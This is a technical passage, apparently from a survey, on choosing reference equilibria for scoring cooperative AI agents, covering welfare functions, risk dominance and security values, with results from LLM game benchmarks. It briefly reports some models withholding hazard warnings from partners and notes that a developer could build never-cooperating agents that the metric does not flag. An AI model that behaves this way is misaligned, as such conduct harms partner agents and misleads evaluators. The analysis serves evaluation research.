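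In comparable single-player problems, the shortfall is typically of order $\sqrt{T}$. Here it grows faster because the benchmark can jump. Tossou and colleagues describe two games that the data might not yet distinguish, one with egalitarian payoffs of $(1/2 + \varepsilon, 1/2 + \varepsilon)$ and the other with $(1/2, 1)$. A tiny error in the estimated payoffs then moves the second player's reference by almost one half. Anyone who calculates an egalitarian reference from estimated payoffs could run into the same problem.

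The egalitarian solution also depends on the scale of each player's payoffs. In DiGiovanni and Zell's example, two friends can agree on payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 5), or any lottery between them, and they get nothing if they disagree. The egalitarian solution gives each of them 5/6. If the second friend's payoffs are divided by 5, the game becomes symmetric and each gets 1/2, which is 2.5 for the second friend in the original units. Changing only the units of the second friend's payoffs therefore lowers the first friend's reference payoff from 5/6 to 1/2.

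### Agents trained on different welfare functions

If two developers choose different welfare functions, each may build an agent that cooperates well by its own standard. Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when such agents meet. They use the term "normative disagreement" for a conflict between the principles that agents use to choose among mutually beneficial outcomes.

Stastny and colleagues' main algorithm is a form of tit-for-tat for games with many steps. It first trains a cooperative strategy that maximizes a given welfare function and a punishment strategy that minimizes the partner's payoff. When the agent detects that its partner has departed from the cooperative strategy, it punishes for a while and then returns to cooperating. They trained some agents on the sum of payoffs and others on the sum minus a penalty for inequality. They also tested LOLA, an algorithm with no explicit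 welfare function in which an agent accounts for how its behavior affects its partner's learning.

Two of the four environments were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. The others were repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and a modified coin game in which two coins appear at a time. Both players have to step on the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and only the player of the matching color can collect the "disagreement coin". Always collecting the cooperation coin maximizes the sum of payoffs but benefits one player more. Under a welfare function that penalizes inequality, the other player sometimes takes the disagreement coin.

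Stastny and colleagues compared self-play, where agents play partners they trained with, and cross-play, where they play partners that trained separately. To score a pair, they calculated a fraction for every welfare function in the experiment and took the highest. The fraction is

$$\frac{w_{\text{pair}} - w_{\text{fail}}}{w_{\text{best}} - w_{\text{fail}}}$$

where $w_{\text{pair}}$ is the welfare of the pair's outcome, $w_{\text{fail}}$ is the welfare when cooperation fails, and $w_{\text{best}}$ is the highest welfare that any pair could reach. It measures how far the pair got from failure to the best possible result under that welfare function. A pair gets a perfect score if its outcome is optimal under any of the functions, so the score doesn't penalize it for choosing the "wrong" one.

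In the two social dilemmas, agents generally cooperated in cross-play too. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents from different training runs similarly failed to coordinate in Bach or Stravinsky because their runs had settled on different concerts.

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues built agents that accept more than one welfare function. If such an agent detects that its partner is following another function on its list, it picks again from the list instead of punishing. The table shows cross-play scores in the modified coin game.

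| First player accepts | Second player accepts sum only | Second player accepts inequality-averse only | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents have different welfare functions, they score 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because the players' roles are not symmetric. In the low-scoring arrangement, each agent follows the principle that favors its own role, so one takes disagreement coins and the other punishes it. Stastny and colleagues confirm that their agents sometimes mistook a partner's different welfare function for defection. In the high-scoring arrangement, each agent follows the principle that favors the other, so there is nothing to punish. Making one agent flexible raises the score of 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which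 agent is flexible.

These results come from a favorable setting. The agents knew each other's payoffs, the set of welfare functions was small, and Stastny and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest welfare in self-play. In Bach or Stravinsky, they also discarded training runs in which the utilitarian agents learned the egalitarian outcome. The experiments show that the failure can happen and that flexibility can help, but not how often separately developed agents would disagree.

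Flexibility also has a drawback, because an agent that accepts both functions ends up following the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose the row player can insist on B or be flexible, and the column player can insist on S or be flexible. If both insist, both get 0. If only one insists, that player gets the outcome it wants. If both are flexible and choose at random until they match, the row player averages about 3 and the column player about 1.5, ignoring the rounds before they match.

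Each player does best to insist when the other is flexible and to be flexible when the other insists. So choosing how flexible to be is another game with two pure equilibria that the players rank differently, again with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2). Stastny and colleagues' score can't show which player gave way, because each outcome is optimal under one of the welfare functions, but a loss calculated separately for each player can.

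### How much mismatched agents can earn

In an appendix, Stastny and colleagues derive a bound on what agents can earn when their welfare functions conflict. Let player 1 follow its part of the equilibrium $e$, which maximizes one welfare function, while player 2 follows its part of $e'$, which maximizes another. They claim that neither player can earn more than the smaller of its payoffs in the two equilibria. With $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff, the claim is

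$$u_i(e_1, e'_2) \le \min\{u_i(e),\ u_i(e')\}$$

The bound is too strong. When player 1 follows $e$ and player 2 follows $e'$, player 1 can't earn more than $u_1(e')$, because $e'$ is an equilibrium and player 2 is playing its part of it. Likewise, player 2 can't earn more than $u_2(e)$. The equilibrium conditions limit each player to its payoff in the equilibrium its partner follows, but not to its payoff in the one it follows itself.

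This game is a counterexample:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 5.5 | 3, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 5, 1.2 |

Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. If they play once and have no shared coin, both choosing A gives the highest sum of payoffs (6.5, against 6.2 for B), and both choosing B gives the highest minimum payoff (1.2, against 1 for A). The mixed equilibrium has a lower sum and a lower minimum than either. When a utilitarian row player meets an egalitarian column player, the row player chooses A, the column player chooses B, and they get 3 and 0. The claimed upper bound on the row player's payoff is 1, the smaller of its payoffs in the two pure equilibria (1 and 5), but it gets 3. The correct bound is 5, which holds here.

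In such a pairing, the row player's loss against the utilitarian equilibrium is −2, although the players have failed to coordinate and would both prefer the outcome where both choose B. The column player's loss is 5.5. The row player's negative loss contradicts the original bound, which implies that no agent can have a negative loss in this pairing, whichever of the two equilibria is the reference.

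The tradeoff that Stastny and colleagues draw from the bound still holds in the cases they care about. If a flexible row player would accept the column player's preferred equilibrium, the column player gains by insisting on it, so the row player's flexible strategy and the column player's original strategy are not an equilibrium.

### The same choices scored four ways

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored language models by three welfare functions and by whether their choices formed an equilibrium. Its 1,535 stories are based on a catalogue of AI risks, and each has the structure of one of six symmetric two-by-two games. In one story, a defense minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. A model reads the story from each player's side, in separate queries, and recommends an action. The score on each criterion is the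 share of stories in which the two choices together meet it.

The table shows averages over 15 models, the newest from late 2025. Nash welfare is the product of the players' gains over their lowest payoffs in the game.

| Game | Highest sum | Highest minimum | Highest Nash product | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Chicken | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
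| Battle of the sexes | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Stag hunt | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Coordination | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No conflict | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over games | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Battle of the sexes is another name for Bach or Stravinsky. In chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and exactly one player swerves in each of the two pure equilibria.

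The three welfare functions give the same best outcome in 90% of the stories, and in every story outside chicken. This is mostly because the games are symmetric. In an asymmetric game like the one where (4, 1) has the higher sum and (2, 2) the higher minimum, the columns could be quite different.

Chicken shows how fragile the agreement can be. Both players swerving gives the highest total payoff only if twice what each gets exceeds the combined payoffs when one goes straight. That was true in 61% of the chicken stories. In 33% the two totals were equal, and in 6% the total was higher when one player went straight. When Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs at random while preserving each player's ranking of the outcomes, the best outcome in chicken changed in 67% of draws. The models' average score fell by 8 points, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

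Switching from welfare to equilibrium changes the ranking much more. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average for equilibrium play, 0.73, but was second to last on each of the three welfare functions. In the prisoner's dilemma, its choices formed an equilibrium in 91% of stories and maximized the sum of payoffs in 2%. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the figures were 1% and 98%. This is consistent with the result that changing the reference doesn't change the ranking, because the benchmark counts how often a pair hits a target instead of subtracting a payoff from a fixed reference.

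GT-HarmBench judges agents against the best outcome, whether or not it is an equilibrium. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so two agents that both defect have no loss against the highest-welfare equilibrium, but GT-HarmBench counts their choice as a failure. In the stag hunt, the best outcome is an equilibrium, so the two approaches use the same reference.

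Cobben and colleagues also estimated cross-play by combining one model's choice in the first role with another's in the second, which is possible because neither query contains information about the opponent. On average, the share of choices with the highest sum fell from 0.63 in self-play to 0.57 in cross-play. Claude 4.5 Opus dropped from 0.88 to 0.67, mostly because it kept cooperating with models that defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Scores in battle of the sexes rose by 6 points, because in self-play each copy of a model often chose its own preferred option.

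### Failed coordination and exploitation

The main objection to the highest-welfare reference is that it counts failed coordination as exploitation. In poker, the money one player loses goes to another. But if the row player in Bach or Stravinsky chooses B and the column player chooses S, both get 0. The row player's loss against the utilitarian equilibrium is then 4, although the column player hasn't exploited them.

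This seems to happen often in GT-HarmBench. In the stag hunt, the models' choices matched the best equilibrium in 57% of stories and some pure equilibrium in 76%, so both chose the safe option in about 19%. Nearly all of the remaining 24% must be mismatches. In battle of the sexes, about half of pairs mismatched. In the prisoner's dilemma, around 21% of pairs had one cooperator and one defector, but there the defector got its best possible payoff at the cooperator's expense. A score based only on whether the pair reached the best outcome treats all these cases alike.

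An agent's loss against the highest-welfare equilibrium can include gains that neither player made. These missed gains are still a real loss to the agent, and this reference is meant to measure them. Someone who wants to know how much an agent's way of playing costs its owner may not care whether the money went to the partner or was never made. But the word "exploitability" suggests that someone gained. Calculating the partner's loss as well, against the partner's own payoff in the same equilibrium, could fix this by showing whether the partner gained.

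| Game and outcome | Reference equilibrium | Agent's loss | Partner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: both hunt hare | Both stag | 2 | 2 |
| Stag hunt: agent hunts stag, partner hunts hare | Both stag | 4 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma: agent always cooperates, partner always defects | Reciprocal cooperation | 2 | −1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky: agent (row) chooses B, partner chooses S | Both B | 4 | 1 |
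| Bach or Stravinsky: both choose S | Both B | 2 | −1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky: both choose S | Fair coin flip | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky: both choose S | Both S | 0 | 0 |

If both losses are positive, the players have failed to coordinate. If the agent's loss is positive and the partner's is negative, the partner has gained at the agent's expense. This distinction works well in the first four rows, where only the partner that always defects gains.

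The last three rows are harder, because the same outcome counts as exploitation, mild exploitation or perfectly fair play depending on the welfare function. Baumann notes that, in cooperation generally, one agent may consider an outcome fair that another considers exploitation, even if both know all the payoffs. DiGiovanni and Zell describe how this disagreement could turn into lasting conflict. One learning algorithm they review punishes partners that depart from its cooperative solution, so if two copies pursue opposite solutions, each may treat the other as a defector and keep punishing it. The partner's loss distinguishes failed coordination from exploitation only if everyone accepts the reference as fair.

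Specifying the partner also helps. A best-responding partner knows the agent's strategy and would never choose S against a row player that always chooses B, so any loss against it comes from the equilibrium the agent steers toward, not from a mismatch. Mismatches can still occur with an adversarial partner, which causes them on purpose and lowers its own payoff by doing so, and in cross-play, where neither player knows what the other will do.

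Cross-play is also where it is least clear that an agent should aim for the best equilibrium. In the stag hunt, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts stag more than two-thirds of the time. An agent that thinks its partner will hunt stag half the time would expect to earn 2.5 by hunting hare and 2 by hunting stag. If both players expect this, both hunt hare and each has a loss of 2 against the stag equilibrium, even though each chose the best action given what it expected.

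## Taking the risk-dominant equilibrium

An evaluator who doesn't want to penalize hunters for doubting their partners can take the risk-dominant equilibrium as the reference. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*.

### Deviation losses and beliefs

In a two-by-two game with two pure equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. In the stag hunt, each hunter loses 1 by deviating from the stag equilibrium and 2 by deviating from the hare equilibrium. The products are 1 and 4, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

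Stag is the better choice only if a player believes the partner will hunt stag with probability above 2/3, whereas hare is better if the player believes the partner will hunt hare with probability above 1/3. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes the risk-dominant strategy in a symmetric game as the one with the higher expected payoff against a player who uses each strategy with probability 1/2. If the players' payoffs differ, each equilibrium has a belief threshold for each player, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose two thresholds add up to less than 1.

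In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the row player loses 4 by deviating alone from the B equilibrium, and the column player loses 1. At the S equilibrium, each loses 2. The product of the two losses is 4 at both equilibria, so neither is risk-dominant. If the row player got 4.1 instead of 4 when both choose B, B would be risk-dominant and the row player's reference payoff would be 4.1. If it got 3.9, S would be risk-dominant and its reference payoff would be 2.

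Tripling one player's payoffs triples both products and so doesn't change the choice, which is an advantage over the utilitarian and egalitarian references. But the rule depends only on the losses from deviating, so even very large gains may not affect the choice. Suppose each hunter in the stag hunt also received a bonus of 10 whenever its partner hunted stag. The stag equilibrium would give each hunter 14 and the hare equilibrium 2, but the losses would still be 1 and 2, and the reference payoff would still be 2.

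The reference payoff also doesn't reflect the size of the risk. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses a stag hunt in which two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets −2, −6 or −10. The product of deviation losses is 1 for hunting in every version and 9, 49 or 121 for foraging, so foraging is always risk-dominant. Hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts with probability above 3/4, 7/8 or 11/12, respectively, but the reference payoff is 1 in all three versions.

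The repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a two-by-two game if the players can only choose between reciprocal cooperation and permanent defection. With continuation probability $\delta$, a player who defects against a reciprocal cooperator averages $3(1-\delta) + \delta = 3 - 2\delta$, and a reciprocal cooperator who meets a defector averages $\delta$. The losses from deviating alone are then

$$\text{from cooperation: } 2 - (3 - 2\delta) = 2\delta - 1 \qquad \text{from defection: } 1 - \delta$$

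Cooperation becomes an equilibrium when the continuation probability $\delta$ reaches 1/2, but it is risk-dominant only when a player loses more by deviating alone from mutual cooperation than by deviating alone from mutual defection, which requires $\delta > 2/3$. At $\delta = 0.6$, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player should choose it only if it thinks its partner will reciprocate with probability above 2/3. In the running game, where $\delta = 0.8$, a probability above 1/4 is enough.

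The reference payoff therefore jumps from 1 to 2 as $\delta$ passes 2/3. An agent that always defects earns 1 from a best-responding partner on both sides of the threshold, but its loss is 0 just below it and 1 just above. These figures depend on the two strategies we allowed, and other pairs from the repeated game could have other thresholds.

### Harsanyi and Selten's argument

According to *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002), game theorists want a selection rule because a theory of rational play has to recommend one equilibrium if players are to rely on it. Harsanyi and Selten start with players who know that one of two equilibria will be the outcome but don't know which. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) sets out the steps of their argument.

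An outside observer assumes that each player assigns some probability to the partner choosing stag, and that this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In the running stag hunt example, a hunter chooses stag only if that probability is above 2/3, so the observer expects each hunter to choose stag with probability 1/3. These expectations are not an equilibrium, so the players adjust them. Hare is the best reply to a partner who chooses stag a third of the time, because it earns 7/3 and stag earns 4/3. The adjustment ends with both players choosing hare.

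The same steps suggest a way to handle the tie in Bach or Stravinsky. The row player prefers B if it thinks its partner will choose B with probability above 1/3, so the observer expects it to choose B with probability 2/3. The column player's threshold is 2/3, so the observer expects it to choose B with probability 1/3. These probabilities form the mixed equilibrium, so the players have no reason to move away from them. With this equilibrium as the reference, neither player has an unavoidable loss.

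Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory, however, uses risk dominance only after looking for a payoff-dominant equilibrium, one that is better for both players than the other. Van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance higher while aware that its justification was questionable. The theory therefore chooses stag in the stag hunt, and in the repeated dilemma it chooses reciprocal cooperation over permanent defection whenever cooperation is an equilibrium. It uses risk dominance in only one of the running games, Bach or Stravinsky, where the result is a tie.

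Harsanyi later stopped putting payoff dominance first. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) instead chooses the equilibrium with the highest theoretical probability, estimated from the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy.

The case for payoff dominance is that players know they would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, so they can choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that players reason as a group. They give the example of a bet that pays you $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if that person declines. Accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure the other person will accept, and they suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to that person.

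### Doubt about the payoffs

Risk dominance also emerges in global games, where players are slightly unsure what game they are playing. Carlsson and van Damme introduced this approach in the early 1990s.

In a simple stag hunt, hare always yields $x$, and stag yields 1 if both players hunt it and 0 otherwise. Suppose each player sees $x$ with a small error, and $x$ could be above 1, where hare is better whatever the partner does, or below 0, where stag is. If a player's estimate is just under 1, the partner's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower. A partner with a higher estimate hunts hare, so stag is worth at most about 1/2 and the player hunts hare. Players with slightly lower estimates can expect this, so they hunt hare too, and the argument repeats down to 1/2. Similarly, a player whose estimate is just above 0 expects stag to be worth at least about 1/2 and hunts stag, and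 this argument repeats up to 1/2.

So players hunt stag when $x$ is below 1/2 and hare when it is above. This is the risk-dominance rule, because a player exactly at the cutoff thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. The running stag hunt has the same best replies as this game with $x = 2/3$, so the players hunt hare.

The argument assumes only that each player is slightly unsure what the other has seen, not that the players are cautious. But the players must also consider it possible that they are in a game where one action is always better. Van Damme and Carlsson also show that different forms of payoff uncertainty can lead to very different results, so an evaluator would need some reason to think that the agents' uncertainty takes this form.

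### Rare mistakes, and attitudes to risk

Another argument comes from learning in a population of 100 hunters who are paired at random. One at a time, they reconsider and choose the best reply to the current mix, but occasionally one picks the other action by mistake. If everyone hunts stag, 34 mistakes are enough to push the share of stag hunters below 2/3, after which hare is the best reply and the rest follow. If everyone hunts hare, it takes 67 mistakes to move the population to stag. As mistakes become rarer, moving from hare to stag becomes far less likely than moving from stag to hare, so in the long run the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

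*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) credits this result to Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993). H. Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion about social conventions in the same year. When mistakes are rare, however, this long-run outcome can take extremely long to arrive. Over a shorter period the starting point matters more, which also favors the risk-dominant equilibrium because more starting points lead to it. In the running stag hunt example, a population that starts with fewer than 2/3 stag hunters drifts to hare.

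The result depends on the hunters maximizing their average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average of a random payoff $R$ with

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

A positive $\beta$ gives good outcomes more weight and makes the agent risk-seeking, while a negative $\beta$ makes it risk-averse. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary average. When one equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, there is provably a single cutoff for $\beta$. In a large enough population, agents with $\beta$ above the cutoff end up at the higher-payoff equilibrium, and those below it at the safer one.

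Their formula gives the cutoff for the running stag hunt. Stag becomes the better choice when the share of stag hunters exceeds

$$\frac{e^{2\beta} - 1}{(e^{4\beta} - e^{3\beta}) + (e^{2\beta} - 1)}$$

which is 2/3 at $\beta = 0$ and falls to 1/2 at $\beta \approx 0.28$. A hunter with this attitude values a fair coin flip between 0 and 4 at about 2.53 instead of 2. That is a moderate taste for risk, and any stronger taste changes the selected payoff from 2 to 4. The cutoff also depends on how mistakes happen. If costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, as in the second learning rule that Mohammadi and colleagues study, it rises to about 0.42.

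If payoffs represent preferences over gambles, as game theory usually assumes, they already include the agents' attitudes to risk and need no correction for them. But a machine-learning agent's payoffs are often just points, so an evaluator who wants the equilibrium that such agents would reach has to know how they treat risk. If each agent's reference depended on its own attitude to risk, their scores would be hard to compare. Mohammadi and colleagues show that when the higher-paying equilibrium is also the safer one, it is selected at every value of $\beta$, so the problem disappears.

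### When players can see each other prepare

*Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) gives a reason to expect the stag equilibrium even where hare is risk-dominant. Hunters first prepare either nets for hares or gear for stags. Each then gets an imperfect look at the other's equipment and can call off the hunt, which delays both while they prepare again.

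If everyone hunts hare but a partner occasionally turns up with stag gear by mistake, a hunter can keep preparing for stag and call off every hunt until it sees such a partner. With the payoffs in the running example, near-perfect scouting and a partner who makes this mistake 1% of the time, waiting is worthwhile if each delay loses less than about 1% of the payoff. Kuhle proves that the probability that both end up hunting stag approaches 1 as scouting becomes precise and the loss from each delay becomes small.

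The result depends on each player having a veto. If either can force the hunt to go ahead without losing payoff, hunting hare is an equilibrium again. So the case for a risk-dominant reference is strongest when agents have to act without seeing what their partners are about to do, and weaker when they can inspect each other's plans and back out.

### More players, more actions

Van Damme and Carlsson compare four selection theories in stag hunts with any number of players. The theories agree for two players and generally disagree for more. Werner Güth's theory compares products of deviation losses, the second is Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance, and the third is the global-games approach. The fourth, by Güth and Kalkofen, measures each equilibrium's "resistance", the highest probability a player can assign to its opponents taking the other action and still want to stay.

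In the simplest version, hunting stag gives each hunter a payoff of 1 if everyone does it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always gives $x$. The table shows the value of $x$ above which each theory selects hare, calculated from the definitions.

| Theory | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of deviation losses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
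| Global games | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Resistance | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With five players and $x = 0.25$, the first two theories give a reference payoff of 1 and the other two give 0.25. The product rule is the easiest to extend but the least plausible, because it ignores the number of players. A hunt that needs five people is riskier than one that needs two. Güth himself acknowledged that this might be a major deficiency of the rule.

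In games with more actions, pairwise comparisons of three or more equilibria can form a cycle, with each one beaten by another. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory is meant to settle such cases, but it is laborious to compute and can give odd answers. In *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories*, van Damme (1990) shows that when a game can be solved by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, the theory can choose a different equilibrium from the one that remains.

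Morris, Rob and Shin (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, offer a criterion that also works with many actions. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if playing one's part is best whenever one believes, with probability at least *p*, that the others will play theirs. The hare equilibrium is 1/3-dominant and the stag equilibrium is 2/3-dominant. They show that when players lack common knowledge, an equilibrium is the only one selected if its *p* is low enough relative to a quantity that depends on the players' information. In Bach or Stravinsky, both pure equilibria have a *p* of 2/3, so *p*-dominance doesn't break the tie.

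### What people do

Experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas give the rule some support. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived a threshold like the 2/3 above and found that it helped explain when people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) surveyed such experiments and concluded that making cooperation an equilibrium isn't enough to get most people to cooperate. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating remains worthwhile despite considerable doubt about whether the partner will cooperate.

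The evidence from one-shot coordination games is less clear. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a two-by-two game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but only half of the subjects chose the strategy that leads to it. Both criteria fail to predict play in this game, so an evaluator who wants to predict people's choices can't simply pick one of the two.

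### What language models do

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which safe behavior by one agent mostly helps another. Each of two agents has a decision to make, with one unsafe option that only the other agent can discover. An agent can either answer a local question for an immediate reward or pay to look up the other's hazard and then warn it. If warnings are truthful and agents heed them, the choice between querying and working locally is a stag hunt:

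| | Query | Local |
|---|---|---|
| **Query** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Local** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

An agent that abandons mutual querying loses 0.05, while one that starts querying alone loses 0.45. Querying is the better choice only if the partner will query with probability above 0.90, so working locally is risk-dominant by a wide margin. With three agents, each needs to be about 95% confident that each of the others will query.

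The query rate was 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90% for Claude Opus 4.8, 51% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 27% for Fable 5. Sol's agents succeeded in every episode, so they earned 0.55 each, a loss of −0.20 against the risk-dominant reference of 0.35. Fable's agents earned at most about 0.30 each on average, which is worse than two agents that never queried. They sometimes gave up some payoff to learn the hidden fact but almost never passed it on.

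Risk dominance doesn't explain Sol's behavior. Even a free query would require 70% confidence in the partner, so local work is risk-dominant at every query cost that Malenfant tested. Above a cost of 0.15, mutual querying isn't an equilibrium, but Sol still queried 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30, where the two agents' total payoff is the same either way. Fable's query rate fell from 56% when querying was free to 6% at a cost of 0.15, which looks like caution about the partner. In a separate test where scripted partners always queried, Fable queried in 98% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff.

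Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, put groups of identical models into repeated stag hunts. The agents announced their choices in turn, but a simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them and used the reversed choices to decide the outcome. In the main setting, three of five agents had to hunt stag for the hunt to succeed. Stag hunters got 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while hare hunters always got 2.

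The agents' original choices would have produced a successful hunt in 97% of rounds when the simulator reversed one agent's choices, and in 78% when it reversed four. Actual success fell from 97% to 12%, mostly because of the reversals. Liu and colleagues also compared the agents with a simple rule of hunting stag if enough of the others seem to be doing so. The agents' choices matched the rule's in 83% to 85% of 2,852 turns, depending on how the rule estimated the others' behavior. Llama-3.1-8b's choices matched in only about 62%.

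In Liu and colleagues' main setting, everyone hunting hare is not the risk-dominant equilibrium, although they describe it that way. Against four others who each hunt stag half the time, the hunt succeeds with probability 11/16, so stag earns 2.75 on average and hare earns 2. Harsanyi and Selten's criterion, global games and resistance all select stag, and the product rule gives a tie. The models were also instructed to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium. So the models' willingness to hunt stag is not evidence that language models pass over risk-dominant equilibria.

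The experiment does show that the measured loss depends on whether one scores agents' original choices or the outcome. With 80% of agents reversed, honest agents averaged 1.44, but they would have averaged 3.03 if the simulator had carried out everyone's original choices. Against a reference payoff of 2 for everyone hunting hare, the losses are 0.56 and −1.03, respectively.

### Does this reference excuse uncooperative agents?

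Under this reference, an agent that always hunts hare has no loss against a best-responding partner, and neither does one that never looks up a hazard for its partner. A developer could build an agent that never tries to cooperate in such games without the measure showing a problem. Even with a partner certain to hunt stag, the agent could hunt hare and earn 3 instead of 4, and its loss would be −1.

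The argument for using the risk-dominant equilibrium as the reference is that an agent that knows nothing about its partner shouldn't have to rely on the partner's goodwill. Some uncooperative agents still have a positive loss under this reference. In the repeated dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.8, reciprocal cooperation is risk-dominant, so permanent defection has a loss of 1.

This defense works well for a single meeting between strangers, but it is much weaker when the agent has evidence about its partner, for example because the partner is a copy of itself or has hunted stag in every earlier round. If that evidence put the chance that the partner would hunt stag above the 2/3 threshold, hunting hare was a mistake that doesn't show up as a loss against the risk-dominant reference.

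## Taking the equilibrium that is worst for the player

The "worst case" reference equilibrium can mean two opposite things. It can mean the lowest equilibrium, which pays the measured player least and so makes the agent's loss smallest. It can also mean the equilibrium that makes the loss largest, which is the one that pays the player most.

The equilibrium that pays the player least is the most lenient reference. An agent with a positive loss against it has a positive loss against every equilibrium of the game, so arguing for a different equilibrium can't excuse the result. For example, no equilibrium of the diner's dilemma pays a diner less than 2.00 a round, but a lone Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 when it announced first. A loss of zero against the lowest equilibrium is much weaker evidence that an agent plays well.

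### The lowest equilibrium and the security value

In the stag hunt, the lowest equilibrium is for both players to hunt hare, which gives each a payoff of 2. In Bach or Stravinsky, it is the mixed equilibrium, which gives the row player 4/3 and the column player 2/3. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is permanent defection, which gives each player 1. These payoffs equal the players' security values, so the unavoidable loss is zero in each game.

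For Bach or Stravinsky, this follows from Tennenholtz's theorem on two-by-two games with mixed security strategies. The same holds in his load-balancing game, where two users each send a message over a fast or a slow line and each get half the line's value if they choose the same one. If a message is worth 1 on the fast line and 0.8 on the slow one, the mixed equilibrium and the security strategy both give a user 2/3 in expectation. In the two equilibria where the users choose different lines, one user gets 1 and the other gets 0.8.

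The theorem doesn't cover games in which the security strategy is pure, and there the lowest equilibrium can pay more than the security value:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −10, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The column player gets 1 more by playing left whatever the row player does, so the only equilibrium is top and left, which pays the row player 2. But the row player can guarantee only 1, by always playing bottom, because any chance of playing top lowers its worst-case payoff. So even measured against the lowest equilibrium payoff, the row player's worst-case loss is at least 1 whatever strategy it uses.

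The column player gives up only 1/12 to impose this loss. If it goes right one time in twelve, top and bottom both earn the row player 1 on average. An agent that always goes top has a loss of 12 against an adversarial partner and 0 against a best-responding one. An agent that always goes bottom has a loss of 1 against both, although top would have been safe against the best-responding partner.

Changing the payoffs can close the gap between the equilibrium payoff and the security value without changing the players' incentives. Suppose the row player gets 12 extra whenever the column player goes right. This changes no best response, so the only equilibrium still pays 2. Going top now earns 2 in either column, so the security value rises to 2 and the unavoidable loss disappears. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that for any equilibrium of a two-player game, there is a strategically equivalent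 game in which the equilibrium pays the same as before and the players' security strategies guarantee those payoffs.

Tennenholtz limits the gap in some larger games by finding strategies that guarantee a fixed fraction of an equilibrium payoff. When many users share communication lines, his strategy guarantees 8/9 of that payoff, so the unavoidable loss is at most 1/9 of it. The guaranteed fraction is 3/4 with two lines of arbitrary speeds. In a simple first-price auction it is 1/*e*, or about 37%, so the unavoidable loss could be as much as about 63%.

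### Unprofitable games

Even when a player's security value equals their equilibrium payoff, their equilibrium strategy may not guarantee that payoff. In Bach or Stravinsky, the row player's security value is 4/3, but their mixed equilibrium strategy guarantees only half of that.

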